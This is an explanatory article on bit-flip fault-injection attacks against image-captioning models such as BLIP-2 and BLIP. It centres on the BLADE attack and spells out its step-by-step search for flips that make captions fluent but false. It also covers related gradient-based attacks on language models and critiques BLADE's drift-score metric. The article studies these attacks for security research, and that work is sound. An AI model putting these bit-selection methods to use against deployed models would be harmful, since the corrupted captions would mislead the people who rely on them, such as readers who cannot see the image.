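# Fault-injection attacks on vision-language captioning models such as BLIP-2

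## What is a captioning model such as BLIP-2, and what does a flipped bit do to it?

Image captioning is the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture. A captioning model, or captioner, does this with a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called weights, are set during training and stored in computer memory as strings of bits. In a fault-injection attack, the attacker leaves the picture unchanged but causes errors in the hardware that stores or runs the model. Some zeros become ones, or ones become zeros, and the model keeps running on slightly different numbers. An attack that changes chosen bits of the stored weights is called a bit-flip attack. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) defines it as fault injection that needs only a small number of flips in main memory.

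Much of the earlier work on bit flips dealt with image classifiers, where damage is easy to count because a label is either right or wrong, whereas a caption can fail in more ways. Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe *How a Bit Becomes a Story* as the first study of whether flipping bits in a model's weights can change what a caption means while leaving its grammar intact. Most of the direct evidence on captioners comes from their attack, BLADE. Their main experiments cover two sizes of BLIP-2, which Salesforce Research released in 2023, and its smaller predecessor, BLIP. All three are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images, usually together with text, and produce text. BLIP-2 is old, but *VisMoDAl* (2025), a study of how degraded images affect captioners, still describes it as a common baseline.

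### One image on its way through BLIP-2

Captioners generally have two main components. A visual encoder turns the image into numbers, and a text decoder predicts each word from those numbers and the words already written. BLIP-2 puts a third component between the encoder and decoder.

To caption a photograph of two people sitting on a bench, the software first scales it to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 16-by-16 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that handles the patches as a sequence and passes information among them layer by layer. According to the *BLIP-2* documentation from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model files, this encoder has 39 layers and works with vectors of 1,408 numbers. It outputs one vector for each of the 256 patches and one for the whole image, about 360,000 numbers in all.

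The Querying Transformer, or Q-Former, condenses the encoder's output for a language model that was not trained on images. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) gave it 32 query vectors of 768 numbers each. Training sets their starting values, which are the same for every picture. The queries then pass through 12 layers. In every layer they exchange information with each other through self-attention, and in every second layer they also draw on the image through cross-attention. For each query, cross-attention computes how relevant each patch vector is and adds an average of the patch vectors, weighted by relevance, to the query. The output is still 32 vectors of 768 numbers, about a fifteenth of what the encoder produced.

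Li and colleagues wanted this bottleneck to keep whatever matters for language and drop the rest, so they trained it in two stages. In the first stage, the Q-Former learned from pairs of images and texts, without the large language model. One training task was to generate the text when the text positions could get information about the image only through the queries, so the queries had to carry everything about the image that the text needed. In the second stage, they attached the language model and trained the Q-Former to produce output that the model could use as input.

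A single projection layer then converts each of the 32 vectors to the width that the language model uses for words, and the converted vectors go in front of the text prompt, which for captioning is "a photo of". In the versions relevant here, the language backbone is OPT, an openly released language model with 2.7 or 6.7 billion parameters. OPT treats the 32 vectors as if they were the opening words of a text and generates the caption by continuing that text.

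*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent overview, describes the design as frozen backbones plus a trainable bridge. "Frozen" means that training leaves a component's weights unchanged. In the version with OPT-2.7B, training changes 107 million of the 3.8 billion parameters, under three percent. The version with OPT-6.7B has 7.8 billion parameters in total. The labels "2.7B" and "6.7B", which Haider and colleagues use as model sizes, count only the language backbone. When Li and colleagues tuned BLIP-2 further for captioning, they also updated the image encoder but kept OPT frozen.

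OPT receives all its information about the picture through those 32 vectors, so a corrupted weight in the image encoder or the Q-Former can give it wrong information about the scene without changing the weights it uses to produce grammatical text. A corrupted weight inside OPT could damage the language itself. This division is only a rough expectation, because vectors far enough from anything OPT processed in training can probably disrupt its grammar too.

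BLIP, the 2022 predecessor of BLIP-2, connects image and text inside its text decoder, without a Q-Former or a separate large language model. Every decoder block has a cross-attention layer between the self-attention and feed-forward layers (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *BLIP*). Through these layers, the decoder uses the full set of image vectors again for each new word. The base version is small, with 223 million parameters according to Haider and colleagues. Hugging Face's *BLIP* documentation lists 12 decoder layers and an image size of 384 by 384 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16, which makes 576 patches.

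A flip in a cross-attention layer has different effects in BLIP-2 and BLIP-base. In BLIP-2, only the Q-Former has cross-attention layers; OPT has none. These layers run once per image, before the model generates the first word, so an error there distorts the summary that the whole caption depends on. In BLIP-base, the flip introduces an error again with each word.

### How the model picks its words

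Both models generate a sentence one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and BLIP's vocabulary has 30,524 of them. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A rule then selects a token, and the software appends it to the text and runs the next step, until the model generates an end-of-sentence marker.

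The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token, so it can miss a caption that is more probable overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "two" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "a" 0.4. The most probable next word is "people" after "two", at 0.5, and "couple" after "a", at 0.7. Greedy decoding picks "two" and produces "two people", with a joint probability of 0.25, although "a couple" has 0.28. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial captions at each step and ranking them by joint probability. The number kept is the beam size. With a beam size of two, the search in this example produces "a couple". Li and colleagues used a beam size of five when they tested BLIP-2 on captioning, and Haider and colleagues used three in their attack.

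Both rules are deterministic, unlike the random sampling that chatbots often use. The same image and weights should give the same caption each time, so if the caption changes after a flip, the flip caused the change. With beam search, a flip can change the final caption by reversing the order of two nearly tied candidates, even if the most probable next word at each step stays the same. A flip can also leave the caption unchanged, because a candidate that drops in the ranking at one word may rise again by the end of the sentence.

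### Weights as 8-bit integers

The effect of a flipped bit on a weight depends on how the weight is stored. Li and colleagues kept the frozen parts of the OPT versions of BLIP-2 in a 16-bit floating-point format. Operators often compress a model further before they deploy it. A standard method is int8 quantization, which stores each weight as an 8-bit integer and keeps one shared multiplier, the scale, for each row or block of weights. At one byte per weight, the smaller BLIP-2 shrinks from about 7.6 to 3.8 gigabytes.

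Haider and colleagues use the symmetric form of the method. For the weights w in a row, the scale is

s = max|w| / 127,

and the stored integer is

q = round(w / s).

The weight with the largest magnitude in the row becomes 127 or −127, and the others fall in between. To use a weight, the computer multiplies its integer q by the row's scale s, which gives w ≈ s · q.

If the scale is s = 0.001, the largest weight in the row has a magnitude of 0.127, and a weight of 0.005 becomes q = 5. In two's complement, the usual way of storing signed integers, the eight bits have the values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 5 is 00000101. The table shows the result of flipping each bit in turn.

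| Value of the flipped bit | Stored bits | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 00000101 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 00000100 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 00000111 | 7 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 00000001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 00001101 | 13 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 00010101 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 00100101 | 37 | 0.037 |
| 64 | 01000101 | 69 | 0.069 |
| −128 (sign bit) | 10000101 | −123 | −0.123 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by 0.001, about the size of an ordinary rounding error. Flipping the sign bit adds or subtracts 128 steps, which changes the weight by 0.128, so q = 5 becomes −123 rather than −5. A small weight therefore becomes one of the largest in its row in magnitude, with the opposite sign. A large weight may shrink in magnitude, as when q = 100 becomes −28.

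Flipping one bit of a stored int8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps, barely more than the largest weight in the row. A flip can change a floating-point weight far more, because some of its bits encode an exponent. In the 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit would turn 0.005 into about 328. Haider and colleagues chose int8 models partly because earlier work had found quantized models more robust than full-precision ones, and partly because quantization has become normal in deployment.

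### From one wrong weight to a different sentence

The network multiplies each weight by an incoming number, called the activation, and adds the product to a sum. For example, the weight from the table could sit in the last layer of the language backbone, in the row that computes the score of the word "two". If the incoming activation is 8, the intact weight adds 0.04 to that score. Flipping the weight's sign bit changes its contribution to −0.984, which lowers the score by 1.024.

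Whether the flip changes the caption depends on the scores of the other candidate words. Suppose "two" had a score of 2.0 and "a" had 1.5, with no other serious candidates. The conversion to probabilities raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "two" 62 percent and "a" 38. After the flip, the scores are 0.976 and 1.5, which gives "two" 37 percent and "a" 63. Flipping the lowest bit instead would have taken "two" from 62.2 to 62.1 percent and left the caption unchanged. Even flipping the sign bit would not change the caption of a photograph in which "two" led by a wide margin.

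The model then has to follow "a" instead of "two", which makes "people" a poor choice and may give "man" the highest score. Haider and colleagues report that the intact model wrote "two people sitting on a bench" and that after BLADE's flips it wrote "a man sitting on a bench". They give no word probabilities for this case, so the arithmetic above only illustrates how such a change can come about. Their flips were also in cross-attention layers, far upstream of the final scores. A disturbance there passes through many more layers, which may damp or amplify it, and it shifts the scores of thousands of tokens at once.

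Later words suffer for two more reasons. The corrupted weight stays in memory, and if it belongs to a part of the network that runs once per word, it is used again for each word. The error also accumulates in the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of three text-only language models on 13 tasks, traced part of the damage to this cache, which corrupted weights and corrupted activations can both distort. When faults occurred while the model was processing the prompt, memory faults caused more damage than computation faults on tasks that require generated text, but about equal damage on reasoning tasks. Memory faults had comparatively little effect on the first token. Captions are short, so errors have less room to build up than in a long answer,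 but OPT still generates them token by token.

Most random flips land on bits that matter little. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested int8 models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A few well-chosen flips brought the success rate of some of these models to zero, while hundreds of random flips were harmless. Captions seem easier to disturb. Haider and colleagues found that random flips changed between 31 and 69 percent of captions across six combinations of model and dataset. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a robot arm can reach its target by a slightly different path, whereas a single new word makes a caption count as changed.

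Judging the effect of flipped bits involves three captions. The reference caption is the one a person wrote for the dataset, the baseline caption is the one the intact model writes, and the attacked caption is the one the model writes after the flips. In the published BLADE procedure, the baseline comes from the model after quantization, so the rounding to int8 does not count as damage.

- **Unchanged:** the attacked caption equals the baseline word for word. The flips moved some probabilities, but too little to alter the choice of words.
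- **Fluent but wrong:** the sentence reads well and misdescribes the picture. The man alone on the bench is one example. In others from the same study, BLADE turned a "wall" into a "ledge" and inserted the words "in his lap".
- **Gibberish:** the sentence falls apart. Haider and colleagues show long, noisy outputs from Progressive Bit Search, an older attack that simply maximizes the model's error.

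The second outcome is more troublesome because it is harder to detect. Anyone who reads a string of repeated words knows that something has broken, but a person who relies on the caption because they cannot see the picture has no way of telling that the bench held two people. The grouping also leaves out captions that change but remain true. Some of the competing attacks in the BLADE study even improved the description, so a count of changed captions overstates the harm.

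### What the attacker knows and may do

Studies of bit-flip attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the model well but can change very little. Haider and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's architecture and every weight. This attacker may only flip bits in the stored weights, and may not alter the image, poison the training data or retrain the model. The attacker is limited to two flips in any single weight and, in the standard configuration, 20 across the whole model. Stored in int8, the smaller BLIP-2 would occupy about 30 billion bits, so 20 flips would change less than one bit in a billion.

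An attacker could plausibly know all of BLIP-2's weights, because the model is public, and so is OPT, whose weights BLIP-2 leaves unaltered. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* offers evidence that this kind of reuse helps attackers. The study found damaging bits in openly available language models, then flipped the same positions in VLMs built on the same language-model architecture, without a new search. In the configurations tested, accuracy fell by at least half relative to the intact model.

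The assumption that an attacker can flip exactly the bits they want is harder to accept. Haider and colleagues changed the weights in software and did not attack physical memory. Methods that do, such as Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbors, offer less control. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on the damage such faults could do to the meaning of captions. This is reasonable for an attacker with less control over the hardware, but a better search might find more damaging flips, because BLADE tries only a small share of the possible ones.

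Experiments on captioners mostly use COCO (over 120,000 images), Flickr8k (about 8,000) and Flickr30k (about 31,000), which pair everyday photographs with several human-written captions each. Researchers usually measure caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with the human ones by the short word sequences they share, giving more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset. Li and colleagues report CIDEr scores on COCO of 145.8 for BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B and 145.2 with OPT-6.7B, using models tuned for captioning on COCO with 364-pixel images. Judging by the checkpoint names they give, Haider and colleagues appear to have used the general pretrained models instead, so their intact captioners may have been somewhat weaker than these scores suggest.

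## How does an attack choose which bits to flip?

An attacker who may flip 20 bits has to find 20 useful ones among the roughly 30 billion in the int8 version of the smaller BLIP-2. To test a single flip, the attacker changes the bit, lets the model caption the photograph again and compares the two captions. At one second per test, going through all the bits would take more than 900 years, and that would cover only single flips. Two flips that have no effect separately can change the caption together, and there are about 10¹⁹¹ ways to choose 20 bits out of 30 billion. Even sets of five flips are too numerous to test. *RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026), a study of faults in the chips that run language models, puts their number above 10⁵⁰ for an int8 model with 8 billion parameters.

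Restricting the attack to a few layers shortens the search but still leaves too many bits to test one by one. Haider and colleagues flipped bits only in the last two cross-attention layers in their main experiments. Judging by the vector widths of BLIP-2's Q-Former and image encoder, those two layers contain about 6.7 million weights, or 53 million bits. Testing each bit once would take 20 months for a single photograph.

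Choosing bits at random works badly on int8 image classifiers. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed this with ResNet-18, whose weights occupy 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 bits chosen with the help of gradients lowered it from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The later attacks described here also start from gradients.

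### Estimating a flip without testing it

A loss measures how far a model's output is from some target. The usual loss for text, cross-entropy, adds up −log P over the words of the target, where P is the probability the model gives each word. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, written g, is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Software can compute the gradients of all weights in one backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as running the model forward twice.

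Multiplying g by Δw, the amount by which a flip changes the weight, gives a first-order estimate of the change in the loss:

ΔL ≈ g · Δw.

One backward pass therefore yields an estimate for every bit under attack. The estimate is linear, so it is accurate for small changes to a weight but not for large ones. In the invented example, the word "two" had a probability of 62.2 percent, and its score depended on a weight of 0.005 with an incoming activation of 8. The loss on "two" is −ln 0.622, or 0.474, and its gradient with respect to the weight is about −3.02. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by −0.001, so the estimated increase in loss is 0.003, which is correct to three decimals. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by −0.128, so the estimated increase is 0.387. The actual increase is 0.515, because the loss rises faster as "two" becomes less probable.

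So the estimate is least reliable for the large flips that an attacker wants. The sign bit always ranks first among an int8 weight's eight bits because flipping it changes the weight the most. Other formats need a different choice. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) attacked language models in int8 and in a 4-bit floating-point format, where the top bit only reverses the sign. In the 4-bit version of one model, 500 flips of the top bit had no noticeable effect. When they instead flipped the bit that changed each weight the most, 40 flips were enough.

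The estimate also treats each flip separately, although every flip changes the gradients of the remaining weights. On the int8 version of Llama 3.1 8B, Xu and colleagues flipped the ten highest-ranked bits, recomputed the gradients and flipped ten more, which caused a steep loss of accuracy. Flipping the top 20 or even the top 50 at once did not.

A flip can noticeably raise the loss without changing any words in the caption, so an attacker who wants to change the text has to generate the caption and check it.

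### Attacks that maximize the loss

Rakin and colleagues' Progressive Bit Search (PBS) uses gradients to estimate which bit flips would raise the loss most, then tests the top candidates. In each layer, it flips the bit with the largest gradient, runs the model to measure the loss, and restores the bit. It skips a bit if the gradient indicates that flipping it would lower the loss. After testing every layer, it makes the most damaging flip permanent, recomputes the gradients and repeats the search. The loss compares the damaged model's output with the intact model's on a sample of 128 or 256 images, so the attacker doesn't need correct labels.

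Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AttentionBreaker* that recomputing gradients after each flip takes too long and exhausts memory on large language models. Their attack ranks the layers by sensitivity and narrows the search to a small set of sensitive weights. It then runs an evolutionary search, which scores many sets of flips by their effect on the model, combines the better sets, makes random changes and repeats. On the int8 version of Llama 3 8B, three flips reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 67.3 percent to zero.

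Researchers have not settled which method finds better bits to flip. Khalil and colleagues compared several on text-only models by fault coverage, roughly the share of damaging faults that a method finds. Random injection reached 65 percent in 1,000 hours, ranking by gradient reached 79 percent in 198 hours, and AttentionBreaker's evolutionary search reached 85 percent in 388 hours. The team's own method, which learns by trial and error which weights to add to a set or remove from it, reached 92 percent in 187 hours, but the comparison deserves some caution because the team was testing its own method. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip can be enough on int8 language models where AttentionBreaker needed three or four and a gradient search usually needed more than one.

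How much damage the chosen bits do depends on the model as well as the selection method. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* tested AttentionBreaker's 64 top-ranked bits one at a time. On Mistral-7B, 62 of them cut accuracy by at least half, but none did so on Gemma-2-2B.

PBS and AttentionBreaker both search for the bit flips that produce the largest possible loss, which explains the gibberish. Replacing "two people" with "a man" raises the loss on the original caption somewhat, but the loss is far higher when the model gives almost no probability to any word of that caption. A model in that state has usually lost the ability to write a sentence.

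### Keeping the text fluent

Adding a reward for fluency is a natural remedy, but it conflicts with an attack that works by raising cross-entropy. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 20 means that a text is about as hard for a language model to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. Raising cross-entropy therefore raises perplexity, which the fluency reward is meant to lower.

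Xu and colleagues avoided this conflict with SilentStriker, an attack on text-only language models that predates BLADE by a few months. They considered using a measure of similarity in meaning as the loss, but such measures work on finished text, and the step from word probabilities to text has no usable gradient. Instead they targeted the words that carry the content of an answer. They let the intact model answer a few questions, then removed the adverbs, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, articles, interjections and punctuation. For a question about the tallest mountain, the remaining words include "Everest", "Himalayas" and "Nepal". The attack looks for flips that minimize

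L = (sum of the probabilities of these key words at all positions)² + perplexity.

The first part of the sum steers the model away from the correct answer, and the second keeps the sentence coherent. The search resembles PBS. For each module (a single weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer), it ranks the weights, flips the sign bits of the top ten, measures L, and restores the weights. It then applies the ten flips from the module with the lowest L.

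On the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 50 flips reduced accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 65.7 to 7.6 percent. Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 60.4, but naturalness, as rated by GPT-4o, fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. With the same number of flips, AttentionBreaker reduced both accuracy and naturalness to zero and raised perplexity to about 550,000. Both parts of L were necessary, since naturalness dropped to 8.5 without the perplexity term and accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent without the key-word term. The search needed only two questions to find flips that also reduced accuracy on thousands of others.

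The naturalness ratings are generous. GPT-4o was instructed that it could give 60 to 80 points to text with clear grammatical errors, or even without meaning, as long as some words were recognizable. One attacked model answered that Mauna Kea is the tallest mountain, which is the kind of fluent error the attack was meant to produce. But in reply to a question about the boiling point of water, an attacked model wrote that it was hoping for something "like 0.7C or 1.2C", which few readers would take for a normal reply.

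### BLADE's search, step by step

BLADE applies the same general idea to captions. It also ranks bits by gradient, but it judges each candidate by the caption that the damaged model actually writes. Because this test needs no gradient, Haider and colleagues could use the kind of similarity measure that Xu and colleagues had ruled out as a loss. Their objective for a caption c is

J(c) = d(y\*, c) − λ · log PPL(c).

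Here y\* is the reference caption, which stays fixed throughout the search. The distance d is computed with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a network that maps sentences with similar meanings to vectors pointing in similar directions. d equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two captions' vectors, so it is 0 for identical sentences and close to 1 for unrelated ones. PPL is the caption's perplexity according to a separate language model, and λ sets how much fluency counts. A high J means the caption differs in meaning from the reference but is still readable.

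For each photograph, the published procedure runs as follows, with the standard settings filled in:

1. Quantize the weights under attack to int8.
2. Let the intact model write the baseline caption, whose J is the value to beat.
3. Caption the photograph with the weights in their current state. In the first round, this gives the baseline again.
4. Feed that caption back into the model and compute the cross-entropy loss. Under this procedure, known as teacher forcing, the model receives the caption's own earlier words at each position, whatever it would have chosen itself.
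5. Compute the gradient of the loss for each weight under attack and keep the 5,000 weights with the largest gradients.
6. Score the bits of these weights by |g · Δw|. With eight bits per weight, that makes up to 40,000 possible flips.
7. Apply each of the 100 highest-ranked flips temporarily, alone or in a small bundle, caption the photograph again and compute J. Keep only flips that beat the best J so far and respect the limits of 20 flips in total and two in any one weight.
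8. Apply the surviving flips together and run beam search with three beams. Of the resulting captions, take the one with the highest J. If it beats the best J so far, the flips stay; otherwise, revert them all.

Steps 3 to 8 repeat up to ten times. The search ends early if it uses up the flip budget or finds a caption with a distance of at least 0.4 and a perplexity of at most 300. The algorithm can therefore flip fewer bits than the budget allows, although the paper describes its results as the effect of flipping exactly the budgeted number.

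The attack tests at most 1,000 candidates per photograph, in ten rounds of 100, or about one for every 50,000 bits in BLIP-2's last two cross-attention layers. The ranking in step 6 excludes nearly all the other bits, but it doesn't account for meaning. The loss in step 4 depends only on the probability the model assigns to its current wording, so a flip that replaces "sitting" with "seated" can rank as high as one that removes a person from the bench. Meaning affects the selection only in step 7, when SBERT compares the new caption with the reference.

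This matters for the paper's broader claim that a model's gradients can identify the bits with the strongest influence on meaning. A useful test of that claim would be to run BLADE with 100 random flips per round going into steps 7 and 8 instead of the top-ranked ones. Random flips already change a third to two thirds of captions, so the caption test would have many candidates to select from, and it might account for much of BLADE's advantage. The published comparisons don't settle this, because none of the competing attacks tests for meaning or fluency.

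Haider and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair in other ways. PBS and the random attack worked on one photograph at a time, with the same cross-entropy loss and the same flip budgets. For AttentionBreaker, they ranked layers by the product of gradient and weight, then drew candidates from the most sensitive weights, starting with the top 0.001 percent and widening to one percent, until the loss had risen by 0.5. An evolutionary search of 50 generations then looked for the set with the largest increase in loss per flip. Still, none of these attacks optimizes J, so they unsurprisingly produce less of what J rewards. The comparison also omits SilentStriker, the attack whose objective is closest to BLADE's.

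Several details of the procedure affect how far its results carry over to a real captioner:

- **Direction of the flips.** PBS skips a flip that should lower the loss. BLADE ranks by absolute value, so flips that should make the current caption more probable also take up places among the 100 candidates. The caption test probably weeds out most of them, but each one costs a test.
- **Failed rounds.** When step 8 reverts the flips, the model returns to its earlier state. The next round would then compute the same gradients and test the same candidates, unless the implementation varies them in some way that the published algorithm leaves out.
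- **Choice of caption.** A deployed captioner normally outputs the beam that the model ranks first. BLADE takes the beam with the highest J, which may be the model's second or third choice. Some of the measured drift could therefore come from this selection and not from the flips.
- **Choice of reference.** A baseline can meet the stopping rule before any bit has changed. Haider and colleagues say that this happens when the intact model's caption is already misleading. It can also happen when the caption is correct but describes a different aspect of the scene from the one human caption that serves as y\*.

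The search also produces a separate set of flips for each photograph. An attacker would have to know in advance which picture the model was going to see, or hope that flips chosen for one picture also distort the captions of others, which J does not reward. *Bit-Flip Attack* instead used a batch of images in its search and reported accuracy on a whole dataset.

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) explicitly addresses side effects in text-only models. Its attack makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. Like BLADE, it first selects 100 candidates with a gradient-based score. It then ranks them again with a second score that rewards progress toward the false answer and penalizes damage on unrelated prompts. The search selects one bit per round and ends after at most 50 rounds. BLADE doesn't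 give the attacker this control, because it accepts any caption far enough from the reference.

### How much fluency counts in BLADE

At the default λ of 0.005, the fluency term in J is very small. Suppose the search produces two captions, with invented values. Caption A has a distance of 0.45 from the reference and a perplexity of 60, which is quite readable. Caption B has a distance of 0.50 and a perplexity of 5,000, which suggests a badly broken sentence. Using natural logarithms, the objective gives

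J(A) = 0.45 − 0.005 × 4.09 = 0.430

J(B) = 0.50 − 0.005 × 8.52 = 0.457.

BLADE would rank B higher. At the default λ, a hundredfold increase in perplexity lowers a caption's score by only 0.023, so a slight gain in distance outweighs it. At a λ of 0.1, A scores much higher, with 0.041 against −0.352 for B. The ranking switches at a λ of about 0.011, a little over twice the default.

The stopping rule can keep the attack from ending with a broken sentence when the fluency term does not. If caption A comes first, the search stops there and never reaches B, because A satisfies the rule with a distance above 0.4 and a perplexity below 300. If B comes first, its perplexity is too high to stop the search, and its J of 0.457 becomes the value to beat. When A appears in a later round, the search rejects it because its J of 0.430 is lower. Unless a better caption follows, the attack ends with B, the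 broken sentence.

Haider and colleagues tested seven values of λ on BLIP-base with photographs from Flickr8k. The table shows the drift score, a weighted judgment from 0 to 100 by another AI model, at four flip budgets. The last column shows the share of captions that matched the baseline.

| λ | 1 flip | 5 flips | 20 flips | 100 flips | Captions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 15.93 | 16.75 | 16.35 | 16.75 | 32.0% |
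| 0.001 | 15.46 | 16.23 | 14.99 | 15.84 | 33.0% |
| 0.005 (default) | 16.82 | 16.94 | 16.02 | 14.73 | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 16.86 | 15.11 | 15.86 | 15.86 | 33.5% |
| 0.05 | 16.14 | 15.41 | 16.93 | 15.69 | 33.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.56 | 17.13 | 17.43 | 17.30 | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.68 | 16.30 | 15.65 | 15.83 | 35.5% |

Although λ varies by a factor of 5,000, the scores for a given budget differ by only 1.4 to 2.6 points and follow no clear trend. A λ of 0.1 gives the highest score at three of the four budgets, but this may be chance, since the table has only one value per setting and no error estimate.

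The captions also stayed grammatical throughout. At a λ of 0.0001, where the fluency term is below 0.001 even for a perplexity of 5,000, the judge still rated their syntax between 95 and 97 out of 100, about the same as at 0.5. So the fluency term can't be the main reason that BLADE's captions read well. The choice of layers is a more likely reason, because flips in cross-attention leave the text decoder's other weights intact.

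The search procedure may explain why λ matters so little. The ranking doesn't use λ, so the first round produces the same 100 candidates for every value of λ. λ can only affect the choice among the captions those candidates produce, and there are few to choose from if most of the flips leave the caption unchanged.

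## How is a changed caption scored?

After the flips, the captioner writes a new sentence, and researchers need to score how wrong it is. Standard captioning metrics suit this task poorly because they compare the new caption's wording with captions that people wrote. Suppose the human caption is "two people sitting on a bench", and a simple metric calculates the share of words in the new caption that also occur in the human one, using each human word only once.

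| New caption | What is wrong with it | Words shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man sitting on a bench | fluent but false | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| on a bench on a bench on a bench | gibberish | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| a couple resting on a park seat | nothing | 2 of 7 | 29% |

The false caption scores highest, and the true one scores lowest, below a string of repeated words. CIDEr is less crude, but it also measures wording, so a false caption that repeats most of a human-written sentence can still score higher than a true one that doesn't.

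Cross-entropy, the loss that PBS raises, has a different weakness. A very high loss on the baseline caption suggests gibberish, but a moderate rise doesn't show whether the new caption is wrong. The model may now assign a higher probability to "a man", which is false, or to "a couple", which is true.

Even metrics that take the image into account can miss a single wrong fact. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 33 ways of scoring captions. In one example, a fluent caption mentions two women, but the photograph shows a woman and a man. Metrics that compare image and text vectors placed this caption near the top, as did metrics trained on human ratings. Human raters and a VLM prompted to act as a judge placed it low. This supports Haider and colleagues' choice to have a VLM judge the captions for BLADE.

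### The drift score

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. For each photograph, it receives the image, the baseline caption, the attacked caption and sometimes the human reference caption. The prompt gives the image priority over any text. The model first writes a neutral one-sentence description of the scene, then gives seven ratings from 0 to 100.

| Rating | What it measures | Fixed points in the prompt |
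|---|---|---|
| F0 | Faithfulness of the baseline caption to the image | 0 contradiction, 50 major errors, 100 fully accurate |
| F\* | Faithfulness of the attacked caption to the image | the same |
| M | Misdirection: how far the attacked caption contradicts the image or misleads about it | none |
| SP | Structure: how much of the baseline's form survives | 0 totally different, 50 some edits, 100 nearly identical |
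| Sb | Subtlety: how hard the change is to notice | 0 large rewrite, 100 tiny edit |
| R | Risk: the harm if someone believed the caption | 10 style or weather, 40 minor attribute, 70 swapped traffic sign, 90 or more safety-critical |
| S | Syntax of the attacked caption | 0 broken, 70 acceptable, 100 excellent |

The judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about defects such as bad grammar, nonsense words and self-contradiction. The researchers' software then computes

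drift score = 0.5 · max(0, F0 − F\*) + 0.3 · M + 0.2 · Sb · (50 + R) / 100,

rounds the result and cuts off anything above 100. Several conditions, or gates, set the score to zero: a structure rating below 50, a syntax rating below 70, or a "yes" to any of the five questions. The settings listed in the main paper add another gate, for an attacked caption identical to the baseline.

In the earlier bench example, using invented ratings, if faithfulness falls from 95 to 60, misdirection is 40, subtlety is 90 and risk is 20, the caption gets 17.5 points for lost faithfulness, 12 for misdirection and 12.6 for subtlety and risk combined. The total, rounded, is a drift score of 42.

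Haider and colleagues call the drift score ASR, which normally stands for attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that succeed. Their score is an average of graded judgments, so a score of 16 doesn't mean that 16 percent of the captions became false.

The drift score's one clear strength is that it does not simply repeat the objective of BLADE's search. The search maximizes distance from a human caption and never uses the judge, which compares captions with the photograph.

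### Points for harmless changes

The subtlety term pays out even if the caption has lost no accuracy. Suppose a flip changes "sitting" to "seated". Faithfulness stays the same and misdirection is zero, but with a subtlety of 95 and a risk of 10, the caption still earns

0.2 · 95 · (50 + 10) / 100 = 11.4 points.

A caption that becomes more accurate earns points in the same way. Haider and colleagues write that a caption is not rewarded for becoming more faithful to the image, but this is true only of the faithfulness term.

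The published averages suggest that the subtlety term makes up about half of a changed caption's score. In the tests on BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B and photographs from Flickr8k, BLADE's drift score averaged 15.7 across all flip budgets, and 31 percent of the captions did not change. If the unchanged captions scored zero, the changed ones averaged about 23 points. At the average subtlety of 85 and risk of 18, the subtlety term contributes 11.6 of those points. This estimate is rough because the subtlety and risk averages include the unchanged captions.

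The same calculation gives about 25 points per changed caption for random flips. In this test, BLADE led because it changed more captions. The captions it changed were no worse on average than those changed by random flips.

Another problem is that the judge rates misdirection against the image, so the rating includes mistakes that the intact captioner already made. On BLIP-base and Flickr8k, AttentionBreaker left 86 percent of captions unchanged, yet misdirection averaged 25.4. BLADE changed two thirds of the captions and averaged 25.2. Most of the misdirection in AttentionBreaker's figure must have been there before the attack flipped any bits. Each point of misdirection adds 0.3 to the drift score, so 25 points add 7.5 for any caption that changes and passes the gates, whether or not the change did harm.

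Comparing faithfulness before and after the attack would avoid this, but the tables give only F\*, the rating after the attack. AttentionBreaker changed so few captions that its F\* can stand in for the missing F0, the rating before the attack. On BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B, AttentionBreaker's captions averaged 78 and BLADE's averaged 72. That drop of about six points out of 100 is a smaller effect than the drift scores suggest.

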